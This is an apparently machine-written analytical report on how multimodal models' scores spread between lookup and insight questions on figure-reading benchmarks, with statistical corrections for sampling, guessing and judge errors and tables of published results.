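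Errors of this size can create a wide spread by themselves. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average, so ten equally able models with independent errors would span about 22 points on 50 items and about 7 points on 500. The span also grows with the number of models, reaching about 29 points for thirty such models on 50 items, so the standard deviation is a better measure for comparing studies with different numbers of models.

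Models in the same study usually answer the same items, which makes their errors partly shared. If the 50 items happen to include many crowded charts, every model loses points, but the differences between models change less. For models A and B, the variance of the difference on an item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. It would be √2 times as large if the models were tested on separate items. If the same holds here, the ten equally able models would span about 15 points instead of 22. Wang's examples are mainly tests of coding and mathematics, so the finding still needs to be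 checked on figure-reading tests.

Sampling error also comes partly from the models, since many give different answers when they receive the same question twice. Averaging several answers per item reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from the choice of items. Miller calculates that if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, averaging four answers per item halves the variance of its score, and no number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two thirds. In Wang's example of a coding test with 164 items, the scores of two models tested separately must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models item by item reduces this to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

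Several questions about the same figure provide less information than the same number of questions about different figures. CharXiv has 4,000 descriptive questions but only 1,000 charts. At 50% accuracy, the formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points for 4,000 independent questions. If a model always got all four questions about a chart right or all four wrong, the true standard error would be 1.6 points. Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error, which accounts for the correlation between answers about the same material. On one reading-comprehension test, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

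To estimate the real spread, the part due to sampling has to be subtracted from the observed variance, s²:

real variance ≈ s² − ½ × average of SE(A − B)² over all pairs of models.

Under Wang's rule, the amount to subtract from the variance of the scores is about p(1 − p) / 2n, where p is the average score and n is the number of items. The half is there because the difference between two equally variable scores has twice the variance of each. Suppose that ten models average 50% in two categories, one with 50 items and a standard deviation of 11 points, the other with 500 items and a standard deviation of 10. The subtraction leaves standard deviations of √(121 − 25) = 9.8 points in the small category and √(100 − 2.5) = 9.9 in the large one, so the apparent difference almost disappears. If the subtraction leaves a variance of zero or less, chance alone could explain the spread.

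### Guessing

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question with k options still has a 1 in k chance of picking it. If p is the share of questions it can really answer, its expected score is

1/k + (1 − 1/k)p.

If a model can answer a fraction p of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score with four options is 0.25 + 0.75p. Models that can answer 40% and 80% of the questions therefore score 55% and 85% on average, so a real gap of 40 points becomes one of 30. Guessing shrinks every gap to 75% of its true size with four options, 50% with two and 90% with ten.

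Models can rule out implausible options, but this formula assumes that they either work out the answer or guess at random. DatBench removed the options from the diagram test AI2D and made models write their own answers. The average score of 27 models fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. With four options, random guessing would raise a score of 40.5% to only about 55%, so the options helped models much more than the formula predicts. The weaker models lost the most, which widened the gap with the stronger ones.

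Open questions are harder to guess, but models can still get some right by guessing. DatBench discarded CharXiv's descriptive questions if even one of 27 models answered them correctly without the chart, which removed a large share of them. This condition is very strict, because if each model had an independent 10% chance of guessing a common answer such as "Not Applicable", the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. The models' average score on a category without the images is a better estimate of its guessing level.

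### Grading errors

A judge can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of correct answers that it marks correct, and its specificity, c, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a model with true accuracy p will on average receive the score

(s + c − 1)p + (1 − c).

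If s and c are the same for all models, the judge therefore multiplies every gap between models by s + c − 1. For example, if s = 0.9 and c = 0.7, models with true accuracies of 80% and 50% score 78% and 60%, so their gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same formula and notes that judges still make errors after better prompting or training on human marks.

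Insight answers are harder to grade, so s + c − 1 is probably lower for them. If this value were 0.95 for axis labels and 0.6 for explanations, a true gap of 20 points between two models would appear as 19 points on the labels and 12 on the explanations. Grading errors that affect all models equally would then make insight questions look worse at separating models than they are.

A judge's errors can create a gap between equally accurate models if they favour one model's style. Suppose two models are each right half the time, and the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers from both (c = 0.9). If it accepts 95% of correct answers from the model that writes long replies but only 80% from the other, their scores will be 52.5% and 45%. Uneven errors can also hide real differences, as happened when GPT-4o judged GPT-5.2's and Gemma 3 27B's descriptions on SciFigBench.

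Lee and colleagues' formula can also be used to estimate a model's true accuracy from its observed score q, as (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1). To measure s and c, people have to mark a sample of answers that the judge has also marked. For a judge with s = 0.9 and c = 0.7 and an observed score of 30%, about 200 human marks would narrow the estimate of true accuracy to a 95% interval of 10 points. If a judge is suspected of favouring a style, people need to mark a separate sample for each model.

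### Comparing two categories fairly

A fair comparison of the spread in two categories could go as follows:

1. Test the same models on both categories, and report which models they were and when the test took place.
2. Inspect the items that every model failed, and those on which weak models beat strong ones. Correct or remove the faulty ones.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the models' scores in each category and subtract the sampling variance, treating questions about the same figure as a group.
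4. For multiple-choice questions, divide the result by 1 − 1/k. For questions marked by a judge, divide it by s + c − 1, measured separately for each category. If the judge treats models differently, correct each model's score first.
5. Compare lookup and insight items of similar difficulty, using other models to estimate the difficulty. If there are too few, convert each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and compare the gaps on that scale.
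6. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn sets of figures, and check how often the same category has the wider spread.

The log-odds in step 5 stretch the ends of the scale, where ceiling and floor effects compress differences. For instance, if lookup scores run from 93% to 97% and insight scores from 20% to 70%, the ranges are 4 and 50 points, which differ by a factor of 12.5. In log-odds the ranges are 0.89 and 2.23, so insight scores are still more spread out, but only by a factor of 2.5. Log-odds are unreliable when a model gets only a few answers right or only a few wrong.

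The table below applies steps 3 and 4 to invented results for ten models. It uses Wang's rule for the sampling variance and assumes one question per figure.

| | Lookup | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 400 open questions, s + c − 1 = 0.95 | 100 questions with four options |
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Observed standard deviation | 10.0 points | 9.0 points |
| After subtracting sampling variance | 9.8 points | 8.3 points |
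| After correcting for grading or guessing | 10.4 points | 11.1 points |

The corrections reverse the order of the two categories, but the remaining difference of 0.7 points is too small to support a general claim. Even if each model's score were measured without error, a standard deviation of 10 points across ten models would estimate the spread among models in general only to within about 2.4 points.

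## Measured scores by question category

Published results differ on whether higher-level questions or lookup questions spread models' scores more. On CharXiv in 2024, the spread was about twice as large on lookup questions as on inference questions. In more recent results, the two spreads are closer to equal. On one test of biomedical images, scores varied more on questions about what an experiment means than on questions about which panel shows which condition.

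Papers usually publish a score for each model and category but no standard deviation. Most of the means, ranges and standard deviations below are therefore calculated from the scores in the papers' tables.

### CharXiv in 2024

The 24 models in the original CharXiv results averaged 49.8% on the descriptive questions, which are mostly lookup, and 24.1% on the reasoning questions, which are mostly inference. The standard deviation was 16.3 points for descriptive questions and 7.8 points for reasoning.

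Part of this difference is a floor effect. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o guess the answers without seeing the charts, it got 10.8% of the reasoning questions right, and the weakest model that did see the charts got only 13.9%. In log-odds, which reduce this effect, the standard deviation is 0.72 for descriptive questions and 0.41 for reasoning questions. The spread is still 1.8 times as large for descriptive questions, compared with 2.1 times in percentage points.

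The same pattern appears within the two categories. Every group of descriptive questions has a wider range than any group of reasoning questions.

| Category | Group of questions | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Titles, axis labels and end ticks | 31.2% | 82.4% | 51.2 points |
| Descriptive | Listing elements, such as legend names | 17.9% | 89.2% | 71.3 points |
| Descriptive | Recognizing patterns, such as crossing lines | 26.4% | 90.2% | 63.8 points |
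| Descriptive | Counting elements, such as lines | 29.5% | 85.5% | 56.0 points |
| Descriptive | Counting all labelled ticks | 1.8% | 59.8% | 58.0 points |
| Reasoning | Answer is text in the chart | 9.3% | 50.0% | 40.7 points |
| Reasoning | Answer is another short phrase | 28.3% | 61.6% | 33.3 points |
| Reasoning | Answer is a number in the chart | 12.1% | 47.8% | 35.8 points |
| Reasoning | Answer is a number to work out | 7.9% | 34.5% | 26.6 points |

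Charts with several panels account for some of the spread in scores on descriptive questions. On charts with six or more panels, a sample of open models scored 30–50% lower on these questions, while closed models scored 10–30% lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the open models were trained on chart datasets without multi-panel figures. They found no clear relationship between the number of panels and reasoning scores.

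Models with similar reasoning scores could also have very different descriptive scores. DeepSeek VL scored 45.8% on descriptive questions and 17.1% on reasoning questions, while SPHINX V2 scored 30.3% and 16.1%. Wang and colleagues found that models with strong reasoning scores also had strong descriptive scores, but the reverse was not always true.

We would expect this if an inference question requires several correct readings. Suppose it requires three and errors are independent. Two weak models that read correctly 50% and 30% of the time would be 20 points apart on lookup questions. On inference questions they would score 0.5³ = 12.5% and 0.3³ = 2.7%, about 10 points apart. Two strong models that read correctly 95% and 85% of the time would be 10 points apart on lookup questions and 24 points apart on inference questions. In this simple model, the wider spread moves from lookup questions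 to inference questions as models improve, even if the models differ only in how well they read.

### Small models in 2026

*Penguin-VL* (2026), which introduces a family of small multimodal models, includes newer scores in both CharXiv categories. The names below include each model's approximate size, with 8B meaning 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Model | Descriptive | Reasoning |
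|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 83.0% | 46.4% |
| Penguin-VL 8B | 75.7% | 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 72.2% | 44.4% |
| Penguin-VL 2B | 66.4% | 35.8% |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 65.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 64.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 62.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 60.1% | 27.0% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 36.9% | 15.5% |

Qwen3-VL 8B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, roughly matches GPT-4o's 2024 scores of 84.5% and 47.1%.

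*Penguin-VL* compares GPT-5 nano with the three 8B models. Across these four, the range is 18.6 points for descriptive scores and 14.7 points for reasoning scores. Without GPT-5 nano, the ranges shrink to 10.8 and 6.4 points. Lookup questions again seem to spread scores more, but a range across four models is weak evidence.

Among the five smaller models, scores span 29.5 points on descriptive questions and 20.3 on reasoning questions. SmolVLM2 scores far below the others on both. Without it, the spread is wider on reasoning questions (9.0 points) than on descriptive questions (6.3 points).

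The standard deviation of all nine models' scores is 12.8 points on descriptive questions and 9.7 on reasoning questions. Without SmolVLM2, the figures are 7.7 and 7.5. These results provide little evidence that current small models' scores vary more in one category than in the other.

### Images of biomedical experiments

Unlike CharXiv, SPUR, the benchmark from *Decoding Scientific Experimental Images*, has many questions that require specialist knowledge. Its 4,264 multiple-choice questions cover 1,084 figures from biomedical papers. The figures have an average of 14.3 panels each. The panels include charts, microscope images of stained cells and tissue, and Western blots, which show amounts of protein as dark bands.

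The builders started with 5,632 figures from journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) above 3. Software removed the 77.6% that had six panels or fewer, and experts removed others that did not show a complete experiment. GPT-4o then drafted 7,608 questions from templates that experts wrote. The builders had it answer each question ten times without the image and discarded any it got right at least five times. Finally, experts rejected 28.9% of the remaining questions, mostly for factual errors or because they did not fit the task.

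SPUR sorts its questions into seven tasks in three stages. The table gives results for 20 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two older LLaVA models.

| Stage | Task | Questions | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimating amounts and values | 636 | 48.8% | 35.0 | 9.6 |
| Perception | Describing the shape of cells and tissue | 634 | 55.3% | 39.6 | 10.1 |
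| Perception | Matching panels to experimental conditions | 621 | 52.7% | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Understanding | Finding trends across similar panels | 1,357 | 49.9% | 23.7 | 6.3 |
| Understanding | Combining different kinds of panel | 130 | 58.8% | 29.4 | 7.2 |
| Reasoning | Qualitative conclusions | about 320 | 75.4% | 41.7 | 10.2 |
| Reasoning | Quantitative conclusions | about 566 | 52.6% | 24.4 | 6.7 |

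The counts for the last two tasks differ from those in the paper's text, which lists 567 qualitative and 319 quantitative questions. The paper's averages for the reasoning stage can be reproduced only if those two numbers are swapped.

Drawing qualitative conclusions is the closest of these tasks to insight, because a model has to combine what it sees with knowledge of biology and of how experiments work, and say what the result means. Matching panels to conditions is the closest to lookup. The models' scores had a standard deviation of 10.2 points on the qualitative questions and 6.2 on the matching questions, so in this comparison scores did vary more on the task closer to insight. This is still true without the two LLaVA models, which scored far below the rest. The standard deviations are then 7.7 and 3.3.

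The models' scores varied almost as much on questions about the shape of cells and tissue as on questions that ask for a qualitative conclusion, even though the shape questions require no conclusion about the experiment. The difference is clearer on the log-odds scale, where the range is 2.29 for the qualitative questions and 1.68 for the shape questions. This is partly because Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.3% on the qualitative questions, and log-odds magnify differences between scores near 100%.

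Better reasoning may also not be the main reason some models did well on the qualitative questions. The builders used only GPT-4o to filter out guessable questions, so a model with more knowledge of biology than GPT-4o may still guess some of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 points higher on qualitative conclusions than on quantitative ones, which are harder to guess from general knowledge.

The standard deviations by stage were 8.7 points for perception, 6.3 for understanding and 7.7 for reasoning. The ranking of the models was also unusual in understanding. Ministral 3 14B, a fairly small open model, scored highest with 58.9%, while Gemini 3 Pro, which led both other stages, scored 51.8%. GPT-4o ranked fifth in understanding, compared with 13th in perception and 11th in reasoning. It may have had an advantage because it drafted the questions, but it drafted those for the other two stages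 too. Faulty answers that lower the strongest models' scores could explain some of the narrow spread in understanding.

A different mix of images and questions could also change the spread of scores in either task. On the shape questions, Ministral 3 14B scored 70.5% for images of cell components and 42.8% for images of microorganisms. On the trend questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 60.7% when a question involved one relationship between panels to 34.0% when it involved four.

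### Spectra, molecules and weather maps

*Scientists' First Exam* (2025) covers a wider range of sciences, with 830 questions in astronomy, chemistry, earth science, life science and materials science. Experts chose 66 tasks from their own fields, turned raw data such as spectra and protein structures into images, and wrote the questions. There are three levels:

- **Signal perception** (202 questions) includes counting particular peaks in a spectrum and identifying the shape of a galaxy.
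- **Attribute understanding** (503 questions) requires expert knowledge, for example to estimate a star's surface temperature from its spectrum.
- **Comparative reasoning** (125 questions) requires comparing several images, for example to describe how temperatures in two periods differ.

The researchers tested 16 models, limiting each answer to 1,024 tokens (roughly 700–800 words). GPT-4o graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro often used all its tokens on reasoning before reaching an answer, and scored only 1.4% on comparative reasoning. This one model would change the conclusion, as the standard deviations below show.

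| Level | Mean of 15 models | Standard deviation, 15 models | With Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal perception | 33.0% | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Attribute understanding | 26.0% | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Comparative reasoning | 24.3% | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Models' scores appear to vary most on comparative reasoning when Gemini 2.5 Pro is included. Without it, scores on comparative reasoning and signal perception have the same standard deviation. On a Chinese version of the test, the standard deviations for the same 15 models were 6.6, 2.9 and 6.2.

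Attribute understanding, the level that depends most on expert knowledge, has by far the narrowest spread of scores, so questions that need outside knowledge do not always separate models well. The models may know similar amounts about these specialized subjects, or most of the questions may be too hard for all of them.

Perception and comparison scores have equal spreads but rank the models differently. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.27, compared with 0.91 between CharXiv's two categories in 2024. For example, GPT-4o scored 35.5% on perception and 17.3% on comparison, while the open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 25.1% and 29.5%. The comparison scores therefore add information about the models that the perception scores don't contain.

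The researchers argue that newer models have improved mainly at comparison. OpenAI's o3 scored 9.8 points higher than GPT-4.1 on comparative reasoning but only 0.3 points higher on attribute understanding. The evidence for this pattern is modest, because the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points with 125 questions, and o3's advantage on comparative reasoning was only 3.3 points in Chinese.

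### Figures with several charts

*Beyond Single Plots* (Efat, Song and Tavanapong, 2026) tested nine models on PolyChartQA, which has 2,694 questions about 534 multi-chart figures from computer science papers. People wrote 519 of the questions. The rest are GPT-4.1 drafts that remained after the first author checked every draft and discarded about half. Unlike CharXiv questions, PolyChartQA questions never specify which panel to look at.

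There are three types of question. Structural questions are about visual elements, such as colours and labels. Data retrieval questions ask for values or counts in the chart. Reasoning questions involve comparing, combining or interpreting the data. Structural and data retrieval questions are both lookup questions.

On the questions written by people, nearly all models did best on structural questions, worse on reasoning and worst on data retrieval, although structural and data retrieval questions both involve lookup. The three closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored between 20.5 and 35.1 points lower on their worst question type than on their best.

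Efat and colleagues plot the scores for each question type but tabulate only the overall scores, so the published numbers do not include a standard deviation for each type. The overall scores vary with who wrote the question.

| | Questions written by people | Questions drafted by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.7% | 74.9% |
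| Standard deviation, all nine models | 24.8 | 31.9 |

GPT-4.1 ranked third on the questions written by people and first on those it had drafted itself. This fits earlier findings from text tasks that models do better on tests they wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers, so GPT-4.1 did not benefit from grading its own.

Efat and colleagues also measured how much harder it is for models to read one chart among several. They took 365 questions from an older test and gave the models either the relevant chart alone or a single image that combined it with other charts. The closed models lost 27–37 points when they had to find the right chart first. Two older models built specifically for charts lost only 5–6 points, but their scores could not fall as far because they were already low with the relevant chart alone.

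### The spreads compared

This table gives results for whole categories, with the range and standard deviation in percentage points. It leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on *Scientists' First Exam*. The SciFigBench test reports ranges but no standard deviations by category.

| Benchmark | Date | Models | Category | Questions | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
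| CharXiv | 2024 | 24 | Descriptive | 4,000 | 49.8% | 55.8 | 16.3 |
| CharXiv | 2024 | 24 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 24.1% | 33.2 | 7.8 |
| CharXiv, small models | 2026 | 9 | Descriptive | 4,000 | 65.1% | 46.1 | 12.8 |
| CharXiv, small models | 2026 | 9 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 33.2% | 30.9 | 9.7 |
| SPUR | 2026 | 20 | Perception | 1,891 | 52.1% | 31.4 | 8.7 |
| SPUR | 2026 | 20 | Understanding | 1,487 | 50.7% | 24.1 | 6.3 |
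| SPUR | 2026 | 20 | Reasoning | 886 | 60.8% | 30.0 | 7.7 |
| *Scientists' First Exam* | 2025 | 15 | Signal perception | 202 | 33.0% | 18.6 | 6.6 |
| *Scientists' First Exam* | 2025 | 15 | Attribute understanding | 503 | 26.0% | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| *Scientists' First Exam* | 2025 | 15 | Comparative reasoning | 125 | 24.3% | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| SciFigBench | 2026 | 8 | Comparison | 250 | – | 86.1 | – |
| SciFigBench | 2026 | 8 | Pattern analysis | 250 or fewer | – | 56.0 | – |

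The counts for the small models assume that they answered the questions about CharXiv's 1,000 public charts, as the 2024 models did.

Sampling error from the limited number of questions has little effect on these standard deviations. Subtracting it with Wang's rule lowers them by at most 0.6 points. The limited number of models is a bigger problem, because another set of models could have a different spread.

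A simple formula gives the approximate size of this uncertainty. Suppose the same N models have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in two categories, and r is the correlation between their scores in the two categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of ln(s₁ / s₂) is about

√( (1 − r²) / (N − 1) ).

For CharXiv in 2024, r is 0.91 and N is 24, so the standard error is 0.085. The table below gives the ratio of the standard deviation in the higher-level category to that in the lookup or perception category. A ratio above 1 means that the models' scores are more spread out on the higher-level questions.

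| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv 2024: reasoning and descriptive | 0.48 | 0.41–0.57 |
| CharXiv 2026, small models: reasoning and descriptive | 0.76 | 0.61–0.94 |
| SPUR: reasoning and perception | 0.88 | 0.77–1.01 |
| *Scientists' First Exam*: comparative reasoning and signal perception | 0.99 | 0.60–1.65 |
| *Scientists' First Exam*: attribute understanding and signal perception | 0.49 | 0.35–0.67 |
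| SPUR: qualitative conclusions and matching panels to conditions | 1.66 | 1.25–2.20 |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because several models in each study come from the same company and tend to have similar strengths.

On CharXiv, the 2024 models' scores were clearly more spread out on lookup questions than on reasoning questions. The same was true of the small 2026 models, but only because of SmolVLM2. On *Scientists' First Exam*, scores were more spread out on perception questions than on questions about expert knowledge. On SciFigBench, scores had the narrowest range on pattern analysis, the category closest to insight.

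The spread of scores does not clearly differ between perception and reasoning on SPUR, or between signal perception and comparative reasoning on *Scientists' First Exam*. The second comparison is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with comparative reasoning having anywhere from 40% less spread than signal perception to 65% more.

Insight questions spread models' scores more than lookup questions in only one of the table's comparisons, which is between two SPUR tasks, drawing qualitative conclusions and matching panels to conditions. This comparison is the most selective, because seven tasks can form 21 pairs and some pairs will differ by chance. Matching panels to conditions is also a narrow kind of lookup. Scores on another lookup task, estimating values, had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, close to the 10.2 for qualitative conclusions. SPUR therefore shows that insight questions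 can spread models' scores more than some lookup questions, but not that they generally do.

### The best models now

Most of these results come from models that are now well behind the best. The newest scores depend heavily on whether a model has tools that let it run Python code, for example to crop and enlarge part of a figure before answering. Runs with and without tools therefore need separate columns.

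jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*, a third-party summary, lists CharXiv reasoning scores for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one Anthropic model from June 2026 with different safeguards. They scored 88.9% without tools and 93.5% with them. A page called *Claude Opus 4.6* summarizes older results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. It includes FigQA, the figure questions in LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, gives FigQA scores for Claude Opus 4.8.

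| | CharXiv reasoning, no tools | CharXiv reasoning, with tools | FigQA, no tools | FigQA, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | – | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86.1% | – | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 80.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | – | – |

Scores for the same model can vary between reports. Mowshowitz gives Mythos Preview 82.4% on FigQA without tools, 2.7 points higher than in the table, and 89.3% with tools. Small differences between models' scores may therefore mean little.

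Tools bring models' scores closer together. On FigQA, Mythos Preview was 21.2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 without tools and 13.9 points ahead with them. Most of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, because the gap in log-odds hardly changed (1.02 without tools and 0.99 with them). On CharXiv, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 shrank with tools from 8.4 points to 3.6, and in log-odds from 0.66 to 0.48. Here the tools seem to have helped the weaker model catch up, possibly because enlarging a figure helps most when a model has trouble with small details.

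Progress has been slower on ChartQA Pro, the hard chart test. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 all scored between 69% and 74%, with or without tools. The DatBench team found many faulty items in the test, and faulty answers could explain part of this plateau.

Surge AI's *Chartography* is a newer test of specialized charts that professionals use, including survival curves from medical studies, contour maps and the Bode plots engineers use to show how a system responds to different frequencies. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 71.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 71.0%, Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.3% and GPT-6 Sol with 53.6%. The lowest of the 42 models on the leaderboard scored 9.0%, and the standard deviation across all 42 was 16.4 points. The leaderboard includes each model's reasoning setting but no information about tools. It does not yet include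 Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Chartography separates strong models that score close together on CharXiv. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were 8.4 points apart on CharXiv's reasoning questions without tools, but 18.9 points apart on Chartography, where they scored 15.9% and 34.8%. The gap is also wider in log-odds (1.04 compared with 0.66), so CharXiv's ceiling does not fully explain the difference. Chartography's charts are more specialized, and its questions test perception, knowledge of the field and multi-step reasoning. Surge AI publishes only one overall score for each model, so readers can't tell from the leaderboard which of these abilities separates the models.

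Comparisons of the best models on CharXiv have a similar gap because they include only the reasoning score. Lookup questions probably no longer separate these models much, since even Qwen3-VL 8B answers 83% of the descriptive questions correctly.

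## Where the path from image to conclusion breaks

To find out which abilities separate models, researchers have to examine the steps behind each answer, from finding the right panel to drawing a conclusion.

Attribution means identifying which object, condition and panel a piece of evidence belongs to. Readout means extracting the value, pattern or comparison at a given place in the figure. An insight question requires both, and then a conclusion about what the evidence means.

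### How errors build up over several steps

Suppose model A gets each step right 95% of the time and model B 85% of the time, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Their chances of getting all k steps right are 0.95ᵏ and 0.85ᵏ.

| Steps | Model A | Model B | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 52.2% | 29 points | 1.4 |
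| 12 | 54.0% | 14.2% | 40 points | 2.0 |
| 30 | 21.5% | 0.8% | 21 points | 3.6 |

The gap grows at first because model B's errors accumulate faster. It later shrinks because both models fail most questions, which is a floor effect, so in log-odds it keeps growing. For per-step accuracies p and q, with p the higher, the gap in percentage points is widest at

k = ln(ln q / ln p) / ln(p / q).

The gap in scores between models A and B is widest at about 10 steps. For two stronger models, with per-step accuracies of 99% and 97%, it is widest at about 54. Longer questions can therefore spread scores more, even if the models differ only in per-step accuracy.

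Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a blurry or crowded figure makes every step harder. Suppose both models get every step right on half the figures, which are clear, but have per-step accuracies of 90% and 70% on the other half. Their average per-step accuracies are still 95% and 85%, but the gap between their scores is now 21 points after four steps and 13 after twelve. Clustered errors can remove much of the extra spread that the simple formula predicts.

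### CrossPanel's audit of correct answers

Researchers need a separate mark for each step to test whether errors cluster. Lu and colleagues provide this in CrossPanel, which has 2,650 multiple-choice questions about figures with several panels. Biology, medicine, materials science and chemistry account for 86% of the questions. Each question comes with the figure, any necessary definitions, panel descriptions and four options. People reviewed every question and reference answer against the figure.

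In 495 "parallel" questions, a model can look up the pieces of evidence separately and then combine them. In the other 2,155 "dependent" questions, one finding determines where to look next. For example, a model might have to find the treatment group with a particular sensory score at six months, then read that group's motor score at twelve months.

| | Mean of 15 models | Range | Standard deviation |
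|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel questions | 67.0% | 38.6 points | 11.9 |
| Dependent questions | 47.3% | 38.9 points | 12.3 |

Every model scored lower on dependent questions than on parallel ones, but scores varied no more between models on dependent questions. The 20-point difference between the mean scores overstates how much dependence lowers scores, because the two types of question come partly from different sets of figures. Within the set that supplied most of the dependent questions, 14 of the 15 models scored 4 to 13 points higher on parallel questions, and the remaining model scored about the same on both.

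Lu and colleagues then audited each model's explanations for the same 251 questions, 3,765 responses in all. GPT-6 Astra, working from reference records that people had reviewed, judged four facts in each response:

- **Object:** whether the model chose the right sample, group or other entity.
- **Condition:** whether it used the right context and comparison rule, such as the treatment, the time, or the mean rather than the maximum.
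- **Binding:** whether it matched the chosen object to the right evidence in another panel.
- **Query:** whether it correctly read, compared or calculated what was at that place.

The first three concern attribution and the last concerns readout. The judge labelled each fact as supported, explicitly wrong, not shown or unresolved. A response is jointly correct if its answer is right and all four facts are supported:

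J = A × O × C × B × Q,

where each letter on the right is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best, with 190 correct answers. Sixteen of these contained an explicit factual error and eight lacked support for at least one fact, leaving 166 jointly correct responses (66.1% of all its responses). Molmo2-8B gave 113 correct answers, but 64 contained an explicit error and only 36 responses were jointly correct. Across the 15 models, the share of correct answers with an explicit error ranged from 8.42% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 56.64% for Molmo2-8B.

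Some of these errors are small. InternVL3.5-38B named the right protein state in one figure but reported a change of about −10 percentage points instead of −6. Others concern the experiment itself. Qwen3.5-4B chose the correct option about T cells after misreading the treated samples' markers as those of the controls.

Lucky guesses probably explain many of the unsupported correct answers. If a model either solves a question or picks one of four options at random, and its score is s, the share of its correct answers that are lucky is (1 − s) / (3s). This gives 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 41% for Molmo2-8B. Guessing also narrows the spread of scores. The standard deviation was 10.5 points for answers and 16.2 for joint correctness. Correcting the answer scores for random guessing raises the 10.5 to 14.0, so guessing could account for more than half of the difference.

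Requiring correct evidence can also change which model scores higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 181 correct answers and GPT-5.4 mini gave 179, but when the evidence also had to be correct, DeepSeek's count fell to 144 and GPT-5.4 mini's to 157. The judge and GPT-5.4 mini are both OpenAI models, so a preference for a familiar style may have contributed to this reversal.

### Testing whether the errors are independent

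If the four facts failed independently, the share of responses with all four supported would equal the product of their separate shares. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite this is

0.853 × 0.908 × 0.944 × 0.805 = 58.9%.

Its actual joint score was 66.1%, even though joint correctness also requires the right answer. All 15 models had joint scores 5 to 12 points higher than their products. Errors therefore cluster, although omissions may explain part of this, because a very short explanation can leave out several facts at once and the audit treats an omitted fact as unsupported.

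This clustering hardly changed the spread. The products range from 8.5% to 58.9%, a spread of 50 points, and the actual joint scores from 14.3% to 66.1%, a spread of 52. On these questions, the independence formula underestimates how often models get everything right but gives about the right spread. This may not hold for questions with many more steps.

### Which step separates the models

The step that separates CrossPanel's models most is readout.

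| Fact | Mean | Lowest | Highest | Range | Standard deviation | Range in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 72.4% | 59.4% | 86.1% | 26.7 points | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Condition | 84.6% | 70.5% | 95.2% | 24.7 points | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Binding | 88.2% | 76.1% | 94.4% | 18.3 points | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Query (readout) | 54.2% | 26.7% | 80.5% | 53.8 points | 15.4 | 2.4 |

Readout was also the most common source of explicit errors for every model. But the table exaggerates how much more widely scores vary for readout than for condition. Many models identify more than 90% of conditions correctly, which leaves little room for differences at the top. In log-odds, the range is only slightly wider for readout than for condition.

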